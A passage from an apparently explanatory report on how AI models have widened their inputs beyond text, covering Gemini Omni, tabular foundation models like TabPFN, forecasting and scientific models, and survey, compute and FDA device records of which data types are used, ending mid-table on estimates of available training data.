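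Google's Gemini Omni is one example of what a leading company offered in late 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes it as able to create "anything from any input", starting with video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the technical summary from its launch in May, lists text, images, sound and video as inputs and video with sound as the output. At first the only sound a user could supply was a voice to imitate, and Google promised to add separate image and sound outputs later.

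The version for developers had a different list of inputs and outputs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists text and video as both, images as inputs only, and audio as "not supported". Since the original model's videos have sound, this may mean only that developers cannot send or request separate sound files. Such differences make it hard to give a single list of what a commercial model accepts.

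Version 1.2 followed on 5 November. It can generate and edit 15-second clips and costs 30% less, according to *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026). *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) notes that the clips are 50% longer than before and that users can revise them over several requests. At launch, Google DeepMind listed complex motion, accurate writing and complete consistency between edits as remaining difficulties.

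Google still has other models alongside Omni. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page links to separate models for images, speech, music, interactive worlds and robots, and to Veo, an older line of video models. The general-purpose model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) accepts text, images, sound and video but returns only text.

Google has also published very little about how Omni works. Google DeepMind describes it as a transformer with native support for its four types of input, and as a combination of Gemini's intelligence with Google's generative media models. These descriptions could fit one network or several connected ones, so people outside Google cannot tell which kind of fusion it uses.

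## How far have models come with tables, measurements and scientific data?

Tables were among the first inputs to machine learning, but deep learning took longer to improve predictions from them than from most other inputs. Ten years after AlexNet, groups of decision trees still usually made the best predictions from tables. By 2026, transformers trained on synthetic tables had overtaken the trees on small and medium-sized datasets. Deep learning has also done well with data on proteins, DNA, weather and the night sky, mostly through specialist models. Few general language models take in such data directly.

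### Why decision trees stayed ahead

An ensemble combines hundreds of decision trees like the small one that sorted the irises. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the rows and averages the trees' answers. Gradient boosting builds the trees one at a time, each predicting the error that remains. If the first tree values a £340,000 house at £300,000, the next one learns to predict the missing £40,000. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular programs for gradient boosting.

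In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three kinds of tree ensemble with four neural networks on 45 datasets. They trained on at most 10,000 rows and removed missing values. Poor settings can make a good method look bad, so they tried about 400 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. The tree ensembles performed better however many combinations were tried, and each attempt generally took less time than with a network. The performance gap was smaller on tables with only numerical columns, but most of it remained.

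They then altered the data to find out why, and proposed three reasons:

- **Irregular patterns.** Trees can learn sudden jumps, while neural networks tend to learn smooth curves. When the researchers smoothed out the answers in the training data, the trees got much worse and the networks hardly changed. On electricity data with only two columns, a random forest was right 85% of the time and a simple network 80%, both with default settings.
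- **Useless columns.** Gradient boosting did almost as well after losing the less important half of its columns, so many tables contain a lot of irrelevant information. Adding columns of random numbers hurt simple networks more than trees.
- **Columns with their own meaning.** A tree tests one column at a time, such as age or weight. A simple network starts by mixing columns, and learns equally well if someone has already mixed them.

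The researchers tested the third reason by rotating the data, which replaces each column with a mixture of the original columns. For example, age a and weight w could become u = (a + w)/√2 and v = (a − w)/√2. This loses no information, but the test "a < 40" becomes "(u + v)/√2 < 40", which a tree can only approximate with many separate tests of u and v. After random rotations, the networks beat the trees.

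The study mainly covered medium-sized tables. On the few datasets with enough rows to train on 50,000 of them, the extra data narrowed the gap in most cases.

Another obstacle was that tables had no obvious equivalent of ImageNet, from which a network could learn once and apply its knowledge widely. A language model can reuse what it learned from one document on the next because a word means much the same in most documents, but the number 7 might be a dose in one table and a shoe size in another. Most tables are also small. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) found in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a popular archive, had fewer than 10,000 rows.

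### How TabPFN reads a whole table

Hollmann and colleagues got around this by inventing the training data. Their model, TabPFN, learns in four steps:

1. A program draws a random causal graph, which is a set of quantities where some affect others.
2. For each row, it starts with random noise and calculates every quantity from its causes, using randomly chosen formulas.
3. It makes some quantities the columns of a table and another the target, then hides the target in some of the rows.
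4. A transformer predicts the hidden values, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors.

For instance, A could be random, B could be 2A plus some noise, and C could be 1 whenever B is above 3. The model might then have to predict B from A and C. Training TabPFN on about 100 million such tables took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

Suppose a hospital has a table of 1,000 patients with known diagnoses and 50 without. TabPFN takes in all 1,050 rows and predicts the 50 missing diagnoses in a single pass, without changing its parameters. It learns from the examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Models that work this way on tables are called tabular foundation models.

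The network keeps a separate vector for each cell, or for a small group of cells. In every layer, a cell attends first to the other cells in its row and then to the other cells in its column. Rows for patients without a diagnosis attend only to rows for patients with one, so they cannot affect each other's predictions. The design does not depend on the order of the rows or columns, so it suits tables much better than a design that treats them as sentences.

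In theory, the model approximates this calculation, which *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a later set of tabular models, sets out:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

D is the set of rows with known answers, x is a new row and y is its missing value. Each φ is one process that could have produced the table. The prediction is an average over all these processes, with more weight on those that fit the known rows better. If only two processes were possible, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the first gave a patient a 90% chance of having a disease and the second gave 40%, the prediction would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, or 80%. Real tables have far too many possible processes to add up, so the transformer learns to approximate the average. How well this works depends on how closely the invented tables resemble the real one.

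This design deals with the earlier problems fairly directly. Some of the random formulas are decision trees, so TabPFN trains on data with sudden jumps. Some columns have no connection to the target, so it has to learn to ignore them. Because each cell has its own vector, the columns are not mixed together at the start.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On classification with default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 in 2.8 seconds, while CatBoost averaged 0.752, rising to 0.822 after four hours of tuning. The rescaling makes small differences look large, but TabPFN also matched CatBoost's accuracy with half as many training rows. It also won on the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues.

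TabPFN was slow at making individual predictions, though, which matters to a bank checking card payments as they happen. With 10,000 training rows and 10 columns, it needed 0.2 seconds for each new prediction, while CatBoost needed 0.0002 seconds.

### The best tabular models of 2026

The first TabPFN could handle only a small spreadsheet. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the developer Prior Labs, gives these limits for later versions:

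| Version | Released | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a limit of 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5 but describes such limits as soft, so they are recommendations more than hard limits.

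The main public comparison is TabArena, which has 51 datasets and rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. A model rated d points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports ratings of 1,883 for Google's TabFM and 1,483 for a tuned ensemble of LightGBM models, which use decision trees, so TabFM should win about 91% of their comparisons. RealMLP, a fairly conventional neural network, scored 1,558 after tuning, so trees had lost their lead to ordinary networks as well as to pretrained ones.

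The top-ranked model on TabArena changes quickly. TabPFN-3.5 was first in September, 84 points ahead of TabFM. *Seldon TFM family* reports that LimiX-2-1016 was first by 16 November. Seldon ranked fourth of 109 entries, also behind Kumo-Tabular.

Designed features are also still used. *TabFM* (2026) describes a version in which a general language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, helps prepare the data and design new columns for each dataset. This version scored higher than TabFM alone, with the same parameters.

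TabArena mostly contains small tables whose rows are in no particular order or group, which suits these models. *Beyond IID* (2026) set a harder test with 142 datasets, chosen from 1,128 and including some with a million rows. In some of the 142, the model had to predict later events from earlier ones, or make predictions for a hospital or country that was missing from the training data.

Tabular foundation models were clearly the best on half of these datasets and tied for the best on another 20%. Trees or conventional networks won on the remaining 30%. Only two properties of a dataset predicted a poor result for the foundation models: having more than 100,000 training rows, and requiring predictions for new groups, such as an unfamiliar hospital. Tables over time also seemed to be a weakness until the researchers accounted for the fact that many of them were very large. Several of the researchers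 work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of such models.

TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best older methods on data from new groups and later dates, although Prior Labs ran the tests on groups slightly differently. Tuned conventional networks still performed best on the largest tables. Memory is also a problem. In the Seldon developers' own tests, seven models, including Seldon+ and Kumo-Tabular, failed on the same two large datasets.

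Dataset size matters in the same way for hospital records. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease. XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive care records, 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other. A company with a few thousand rows now has good reason to try a pretrained model first, but a company with millions of rows should still compare it with tree-based models such as XGBoost.

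### Forecasting from time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as hourly electricity use. Forecasting models have changed in much the same way as models for tables. Early pretrained models mostly handled one series at a time, as *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) describes, but the newest ones can also use related series without further training.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from Amazon. It takes in up to 8,192 past time steps, along with related series such as the weather or a shop's planned discounts. It forecasts up to 1,024 steps ahead and gives a range for each step, such as a 90% chance that sales stay below 120. The model cuts each series into patches, as a Vision Transformer does with a picture. Its layers alternate between attending across time within one series and attending across related series at the same point in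 time. Much of its training data was synthetic, including all the examples in which one series affects another.

On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2 cut error, relative to a simple seasonal forecast, by 5.2 percentage points more than its strongest rival did. Using related time series as extra inputs accounted for 4.1 points of Chronos-2's reduction, so those inputs probably explain most of its lead.

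One of the researchers' case studies shows how much those inputs can matter. They forecast the flow of water at 1,582 places in Germany and scored the results with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Chronos-2, a general forecasting model that had never trained on river data, had a median score of 0.15 when given only past flow and 0.68 when also given the weather. A specialist model trained on these rivers scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched it after some training on the same data.

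Extra inputs can also make forecasts worse. In *t0* (2026), a different forecasting model did worse on 11 of 30 tasks when it was given related series whose future values were known. The worst case was an electricity forecast, whose score was 15% worse with weather data.

### Proteins, DNA, weather and astronomy

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and the best-known model for them, AlphaFold, predicts the shape from the chain. ESM3, which Thomas Hayes and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2025, takes in any mixture of a protein's sequence, shape and function, with parts missing, and fills in the rest. It turns shapes into discrete tokens with a codebook, much as Chameleon does with pictures. The researchers used it to design new fluorescent proteins and made dozens of the candidates in a laboratory. One glowed brightly although only 58% of its sequence matched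 the closest known fluorescent protein. This is strong evidence that ESM3 can produce working proteins unlike its training examples, but not of how often its designs will work.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes in a stretch of DNA about a million letters long. Each letter is one of four, so the input holds at most about 2 million bits. The output is far larger. It consists of thousands of predictions along the stretch, such as how active a gene is in a certain type of cell or where proteins attach. To study a mutation, a researcher runs the model with and without the changed letter and compares the results. Žiga Avsec and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations.

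Weather models have much larger inputs. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, takes in two recent states of the atmosphere. Each has more than 80 measurements at about a million points, or over 80 million numbers. GenCast uses diffusion to generate the weather 12 hours later, and repeats this step to forecast 15 days ahead. Running it many times gives a range of possible outcomes. It beat the leading conventional system, from the European weather centre, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Google's next model, WeatherNext 2, followed in November 2025 and improved on its predecessor for 99.9% of combinations of variable and forecast time.

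Conventional physics software prepares these inputs by combining readings from satellites, balloons and weather stations into a complete map. Aardvark Weather, which Anna Allen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, works directly from the readings. It beat the main American forecasting system on many variables, but its global forecasts used a much coarser grid than GenCast's.

In astronomy, the model AION-1 takes in pictures of stars and galaxies, their spectra (the strength of their light at each wavelength) and measurements such as brightness. Liam Parker and colleagues trained it in 2025 on more than 200 million observations from five sky surveys. It predicts missing types of data from the others and produces a learned representation that astronomers can use for tasks such as estimating a galaxy's mass. The researchers reported that small predictors built on this representation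 could match networks trained from scratch on around ten times as many labelled examples. Needing fewer examples is useful because a spectrum takes much longer to record than a picture.

Each of these models is general within one science. As Ye and colleagues point out, developers typically train models like AION-1 from scratch, so the models cannot build on what a large language model already knows. An astronomer can't ask AION-1 to explain its answer or find a related paper.

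### General models that take in scientific data

A general language model can already accept a table or a stretch of DNA as text, but the length of the input is a problem. A standard 30-second recording of brain activity during sleep, at 100 readings a second, has 3,000 numbers, or 12,000 tokens at four tokens each. A separate encoder could turn every 30 readings into one vector, reducing the input to 100 vectors.

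Intern-S1, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in July 2025, has an encoder of this kind for time series such as earthquake recordings and brain activity. It also handles pictures and ordinary conversation. It receives molecules and proteins as strings of letters, but splits them into tokens using a method better suited to chemistry than to ordinary words. The model has 241 billion parameters and uses 28 billion at a time. A larger version, Intern-S1-Pro, followed in February 2026. Jacob Steinhardt predicted in 2023 that general models would train on unusual scientific data, and Intern-S1 is one of the clearest examples.

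There is no complete list of general models that take in scientific data directly, and the number depends on what counts as general. Intern-S1 is the only well-documented family that combines broad everyday abilities with a separate encoder for scientific measurements. A looser definition also includes language models adapted to one type of data, such as ChatTS and OpenTSLM for time series and ChatNT for DNA, which brings the total to at least four and probably quite a few more. The main commercial models accept a more conventional range of inputs. Users of Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, have to supply scientific data as text, pictures, sound or video.

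The benefit of the extra input is hard to measure for Intern-S1, because the main scores at its launch were for questions in text and pictures. ChatTS offers some evidence. Zhe Xie and colleagues reported that it did 46% better than models such as GPT-4o at describing time series and 26% better at reasoning about them. But ChatTS was trained specifically for these tasks and GPT-4o was not, so the encoder can't explain the whole gain.

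OpenTSLM provides a fairer comparison. In 2025 Patrick Langer and colleagues trained language models on the same tasks with the data either written as text or passed through an encoder. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Data as text | Data through an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying stages of sleep | 9.1 | 69.9 |
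| Recognising physical activities | 52.2 | 65.4 |

The gain for sleep is very large, but the text version scored 9.1, which means it had learned almost nothing. The encoder added only 13 points on the activity recordings, which are much shorter. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from avoiding very long inputs, although two tasks are too few to be sure.

A general model can also call a specialist one as a tool. For instance, it could send a patient's DNA to AlphaGenome and explain the predictions in words. This needs no new encoder, and the specialist can improve without anyone retraining the language model. But the general model receives only what the specialist returns, so it cannot detect anything in the original data that the specialist wasn't designed to report.

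## What records show the widening, and how far can they be trusted?

Famous systems such as AlexNet and Whisper show when a new kind of input became practical, but they are poor evidence of what most people were doing at the time. Reader polls, developer surveys, a database of training runs and a government list of medical products are better evidence. These records disagree about which type of data is most common, partly because some count people and others count models, computation or products.

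### The KDnuggets polls

The longest series comes from KDnuggets, a data mining website, which repeatedly asked its readers what types of data they had analysed in the past year. KDnuggets' *Data analyzed in 2001* (2002) had 136 voters, of whom 55 had analysed text and 11 images. It had no option for tables.

KDnuggets' *Data Types Analyzed* (2004) asked voters which types of data they analyzed, and tables came first. Voters could choose several types. Images received 3% of all 479 votes, but 15 of the 188 voters, or 8.0%, chose them. From 2005 KDnuggets reported the share of voters instead, which it called the best method. Comparing the 3% with the 6% for 2005 therefore makes image analysis appear to have doubled in a year, when it probably fell slightly.

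The question then stayed much the same from KDnuggets' *Types of data analyzed* (2005) to KDnuggets' *What Data You Analyzed* (2017):

| Year | Voters | Tables | Text | Images and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 126 | 81.7% | 33.3% | 6.3% |
| 2006 | 106 | 70.8% | 33.0% | 7.5% |
| 2007 | 120 | 85.8% | 34.2% | 7.5% |
| 2008 | 108 | 77.8% | 36.1% | 5.6% |
| 2009 | 95 | 80.0% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
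| 2010 | 144 | 70.8% | 29.9% | 7.6% |
| 2011 | 206 | 69.4% | 25.7% | 6.8% |
| 2012 | 183 | 72.7% | 38.8% | 6.0% |
| 2014 | 264 | 76.9% | 40.9% | 4.9% |
| 2017 | 632 | 69.8% | 46.4% | 14.1% |

Tables ranked first throughout, and their share in 2017 was about the same as in 2010 and 2011. Text rose by about 21 percentage points between 2011 and 2017, more than images did.

The share of poll respondents who analysed images or video rose only after 2014. In May of that year it was the lowest in the series, although AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition well over a year earlier and nearly all the competition's entrants had since switched to convolutional networks. The polls counted anyone who analysed images by any method, so a respondent who replaced hand-designed features with a neural network would have given the same answer before and after.

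The 2009 figure doesn't fit steady growth. In that year's KDnuggets poll, 12 of 95 voters (12.6%) chose images and video, and in 2010 KDnuggets reported a 39.5% fall, to 7.6%. With so few voters in 2009, the true share among readers could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 21%, so there is no statistical reason to think that it was higher in 2017 than in 2009. KDnuggets also announced a 696% rise in music and audio in the 2009 poll, based on an increase from one voter to seven.

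KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008) told readers to choose at most six types of data, so people who analysed images only occasionally may have left images out of their answers that year.

### Did more people analyse images?

A two-proportion test shows whether chance could explain the rise between 2014 and 2017. It divides the difference between two shares by the difference that random variation would typically produce:

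z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In 2014, 13 of n₁ = 264 voters had analysed images or video, so p₁ is 0.049. In 2017, about 89 of n₂ = 632 voters had, so p₂ is 0.141. The combined share p is 102/896, or 0.114. The difference between the two shares is 0.092 and its standard error is 0.0233, which gives z ≈ 3.9. If the true share had not changed, and each poll were a random sample of readers, a difference at least this large would occur in about one of every 12,000 pairs of polls.

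The 186% increase KDnuggets reported exaggerates the rise because it is measured from 2014, the lowest year. Across all the polls from 2005 to 2014, 92 of 1,352 voters (6.8%) analyzed images or video, so the 2017 share was about double the usual level. That difference is still far too large to put down to chance.

The test can't distinguish between readers changing their work and a change in who read KDnuggets. Voters were volunteers, and their number more than doubled by 2017. If 264 of the 2017 voters resembled the 2014 voters, including 13 image analysts, then 76 of the other 368 (21%) would have to be image analysts to account for the whole increase without anyone changing their work.

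Users of Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models, could be such a group. In Kaggle's own 2017 survey, 18% of the 8,024 people who answered the question about data worked with images (van Valkenburg, 2017, *Kaggle Releases First 'State Of Data Science & Machine Learning' Report*). An influx of these users could therefore explain most of the rise.

The regional mix of voters also changed, but this cannot explain much of the rise in image analysis. The share from the United States and Canada fell from 47% to 36.6%, while the share from Asia, where voters used images slightly more in 2017, rose from 13% to 17.4%. Even if all 13 voters who analyzed images in 2014 had been among the roughly 34 from Asia, a rate of 38%, the growth in Asia's share would have added only 4.4 × 0.38 = 1.7 percentage points, compared with an actual rise of 9.2 points.

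Kaggle's survey does support the order of the data types. It found that 65.5% of respondents worked with relational data (data in linked tables) and 53% with text. In the same year, then, tables came first, text second and images well behind in two quite different groups of volunteers. That agreement is better evidence than the trend within either group.

### Later surveys of developers

By early 2021, text had overtaken tables in at least one large survey. The research firm SlashData surveyed 19,000 developers between December 2020 and February 2021. *Machine learning developers and their data* (Stephens, 2021) reports that, among those working in machine learning, AI or data science, 68% used unstructured text and 59% used tables.

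Text had mostly supplemented tables rather than replaced them. Stephens reports that 69% of the people who used tables also used text, so about 41% of all these developers used both. Another 27% used text without tables, and only 18% used tables without text.

The two surveys reached different people, so the large apparent change since 2017 may partly reflect who answered. Only 53% of SlashData's machine learning developers were professionals, and the rest were students or hobbyists. Students can practise on free collections of text and images, while many of the most valuable tables belong to companies. The crossover may well have happened, but comparing the two surveys can't establish when.

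Two surveys from around 2023 disagree about which types of data are most common. SlashData's *Types of data ML/AI devs work with*, based on more than 6,100 developers surveyed between December 2022 and February 2023, lists text and images as the two most popular. JetBrains' *Data Science*, a 2023 survey by a company that makes programming tools, lists transactional data, time series, images and machine-generated data as the most common, but not text.

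The most likely explanation is again that the surveys reached different people. JetBrains included business analysts and data engineers, and only about 40% of its respondents trained models. Its categories also differed, because it separated transaction records from machine-generated records, and both often come as tables. Tables probably lost their lead among people who build machine learning systems but kept it among people who work with data in general. Images ranked near the top in both surveys, but not in any KDnuggets poll.

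### Computing power for language and vision

Surveys treat a student's project and a company's largest model alike. A record of training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, shows where the biggest investments went. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a table of language and vision models from 2010 to September 2025. The unit is the floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. These are the largest models that Epoch had listed in each category by three dates:

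| By the end of | Language | Vision | Language and vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | T5-11B, 3.3 × 10²² | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10²² | None |
| 2022 | Minerva, 2.7 × 10²⁴ | CoCa, 7.3 × 10²² | Flamingo, 2.2 × 10²³ |
| September 2025 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | LLaVA-OV-72B, 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

At the end of 2019, the largest language model had taken about 1.3 times as much arithmetic to train as the largest vision model. Three years later the ratio was 37. The turning point was GPT-3, published in May 2020, which took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, about 12 times as many as the largest earlier vision model. Epoch credits the transformer for this growth in language models and says vision models "never caught up".

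The leading companies then began to combine text and images in one model. GPT-4, released in March 2023, accepts both and took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, more than any language model before it. By September 2025, the largest combined model was xAI's Grok 4, which took about 13 times as many operations to train as the largest model in the language column.

Some of Epoch's classifications are odd. Epoch lists Gato under language, although this 2022 DeepMind model could play video games, caption pictures and control a robot arm. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted images, sound and video, is also listed under language. LLaVA-OV-72B is listed under vision, though it answers questions about pictures in words.

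These cases seem to arise from how Epoch tags models. Each model gets one or more tags, and it appears in the combined category only if these include both "language" and "vision". Gato is tagged as multimodal, robotics, games and language, but not vision. LLaVA-OV-72B is tagged as multimodal and vision, but not language.

Moving Gato would not change the compute trend, because PaLM, a language model released five weeks earlier, used about 600 times as much arithmetic. But anyone who searched only the table's combined category for the first general model with many inputs and outputs would miss Gato.

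LLaVA-OV-72B has a larger effect. Its developers built it on a finished language model, Qwen2-72B, and Epoch gives both models the same total of 3.0 × 10²⁴ training operations, so nearly all the computation counted for this "vision" model went into learning from text. Without LLaVA-OV-72B and the video generator Movie Gen, the largest vision model in the table is Google's ViT-22B from February 2023, with 1.9 × 10²³ operations. The real gap between vision and language models in 2025 was about 200 to 1, compared with 13 to 1 in the table.

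The same problem affects the combined column. Grok 4's total covers everything the model learned from, and nobody outside xAI knows what share went to images. The growth in this column shows that companies added images to their most expensive models, but it is weak evidence of how much they spent on the images.

Many of the totals are also estimates. Developers of leading models often keep their training methods secret, so Epoch infers the computation from public details. An error of a factor of two or three would still leave a ratio of 37 large, but it could easily reverse the order of T5-11B and Noisy Student.

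### Counting large models

The largest model in a category may be unusual, so it helps to count how many models passed a certain size. Epoch's table has 121 language and vision models that used at least 10²³ operations:

| Year | Language | Vision | Language and vision | Share combining both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2021 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 11% |
| 2023 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 19% |
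| 2024 | 30 | 2 | 13 | 29% |
| 2025, to September | 12 | 0 | 8 | 40% |

Moving Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-OV-72B into the combined column raises its share for 2024 to a third. Some families appear several times, such as Nvidia's NVLM and Meta's Llama 4, each with three versions. Counting each of those two families once lowers the shares for 2024 and 2025 to 26% and 33%, but the upward trend remains. Still, in every year, most of the large models in the table were for language alone.

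Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI models by domain* (2025) uses the same threshold and Epoch's data, but covers more areas, including biology, speech, robotics and games. Its totals are easy to misinterpret, partly because a model can count in several domains at once. Grok 4, for example, is tagged as language, vision, speech and multimodal, so it would add one to each of those four totals.

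The other problem is that the threshold never changes. Training a model with 10²³ operations costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, but the price of computing keeps falling, so more models pass the threshold each year even if developers' interests stay the same. The number of large vision or multimodal models can therefore grow while their share does not. The shares in the table above avoid this problem, although they still depend on which models Epoch found.

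Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes a collection of over two thousand models that Epoch chose as notable, among the largest of their time, or useful for particular research projects. This selection makes the collection much better for following leading models than for estimating what a typical developer builds. Epoch's domain tags also do not separate inputs from outputs, whereas An and colleagues' table of 43 multimodal models does.

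### Medical devices on sale in the United States

Medical devices are products intended for use, so a list of them comes closer to recording deployment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list had 1,614 entries on 15 October 2026, with decisions going back to 1995, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

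For each device, the FDA records the date, submission number, name, company, product code and the medical specialty of the panel that led the review, but not the type of data the device takes in. Researchers who want to know the data type must use the specialty as a rough guide or read about each device and classify it themselves.

Images look more dominant when AI medical devices are counted by medical specialty than when they are counted by function. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that radiology accounted for 76% of the 1,430 devices authorised by December 2025. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* classified 1,357 US listings by function and found that 57.5% interpreted images or signals and another 28.0% made predictions or supported clinical decisions.

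These figures differ mainly because a device's function is separate from its input. Of the 780 devices that interpreted images or signals, 709 belonged to radiology. If radiology also made up 76% of this list, it accounted for about 1,030 devices, so some 320 radiology devices did something else, such as planning radiotherapy or measuring an organ. Most of those probably took in scans, so the function figure understates image inputs. The specialty figure has errors in both directions, because other specialties also use images and a radiology device could work from text.

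In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) classified 1,016 authorisations in more detail. Measuring and analysing images was the most common use, but its share had recently declined. Over 100 devices generated data, and none involved a large language model. The FDA is still working out how to assess medical devices that use generative AI, and published a discussion paper on the question in August 2026 (FDA, 2026).

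The FDA finds devices for the list mainly by searching the summaries of authorisation documents for AI-related terms, or by product code, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. Part of the growth could therefore come from companies using the term "AI" more often. A device is also counted again each time a new version needs its own authorisation, although merging repeated listings hardly changed the shares by function.

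US law also skews the list towards images. Since 2016 it has exempted some software that advises doctors using patient records, provided the doctors can check the reasons for the advice. Software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify. A hospital may therefore use several programs that make predictions from tables of patient data but do not appear on the list.

Authorisation also doesn't mean that hospitals use a device, or that it helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The list is good evidence that companies have built and can sell hundreds of products that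 take in scans, but not of how often anyone uses them.

### Why the records disagree

Each record puts a different type of data first:

| Record | What it counts | Leading type |
|---|---|---|
| KDnuggets, 2017 | Readers who had analysed the data in the past year | Tables |
| Stephens, 2021 | Developers who work with the data | Text |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Arithmetic used to train the largest models | Text and images together |
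| US device list, 2025 | Authorisations to sell a product | Medical images |

The first two measure use. Epoch's data measures spending and, less directly, what leading researchers were focusing on. The device list measures deployment, though only up to the point of sale.

The compute used for the largest vision models grew about 55,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and Noisy Student in 2019, while the share of KDnuggets poll respondents who analysed images only slightly more than doubled over roughly the same period. Compute records can rise faster because a single laboratory can set one, whereas poll results shift only when thousands of people change what they do.

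For text the order was reversed, and wide use came years before heavy spending. In 2017 about three times as many people analysed text as images in both the KDnuggets and Kaggle surveys, yet the largest language and vision models used similar amounts of arithmetic until 2020. Many of those people were probably counting words, which takes hardly any computing power. Companies had a reason to spend far more on text once language models began to improve rapidly with size.

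In medicine, images came to dominate the device list early, and their share has recently slipped as other uses have grown. This contradicts the idea that systems moved from tables to images. Scans were already digital and stored in standard formats, and radiologists' reports supplied many of the labels, so developers had good reasons to start with images.

None of these records covers the use of models trained by someone else, which has become the most common way of using AI. SlashData's *Progression of how developers engage with AI* (2026) found that 88% of professional developers worked with AI in some form in the first quarter of 2026, but only 9% built and trained models. For most of the others, the company that trained the model has already decided which inputs it accepts. A developer who sends photographs to Gemini needs no image dataset and adds nothing to Epoch's totals, and most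 of the surveys cover only the data people work with, not what they give to a finished model.

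## Does adding other types of data make a model more capable?

By 2025 the largest training runs combined text with images. Training on images teaches a model about images and probably helps a little with spatial problems posed in words, but in controlled experiments it has hardly changed general language ability. The benefits look narrower than forecasts tend to assume. Many forecasts expect images, sound and video to keep AI progress going as text runs short, which requires enough of this data to exist and training on it to improve abilities that matter. Enough data does exist, though estimates of the amount depend heavily on how many tokens a picture counts as.

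### How much data is there?

Epoch AI published its main estimate of the world's training data in June 2024. To measure the text, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index. They compared the number of search results for common words with how often those words occur in a large sample of web pages, which gave roughly 250 billion pages. At about 2,000 tokens a page, that is 500 trillion tokens, close to their central figure of 510 trillion. Their range runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

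They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Only 10% to 40% of web text seemed good enough to train on, but training on good text several times can be worth three to five times as much as using it once. The two adjustments partly cancel out, leaving a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which they expected developers to use up between 2026 and 2032.

The same study put the world's images at about 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, together about three times as much as the text in Google's index. Those totals depend on how many tokens each image or second of video is counted as. In 2022 Epoch estimated that the internet holds between 8 and 23 trillion images. If that count is about right, 300 trillion tokens is only 13 to 37 tokens per image. The first Vision Transformer used 196 for a small picture, and Chameleon uses 1,024. At Chameleon's rate, the same images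 would come to at least 8,000 trillion tokens but contain no more information.

Video shows the problem even more clearly. YouTube has said that users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or about 16 billion minutes of video a year. Here is one year of uploads at the token rates of some real and typical systems:

| What the model takes in | Tokens per minute of video | Tokens per year of uploads |
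|---|---|---|
| Transcript, if someone talks throughout | 200 | 3 trillion |
| Sound, at 40 tokens a second | 2,400 | 38 trillion |
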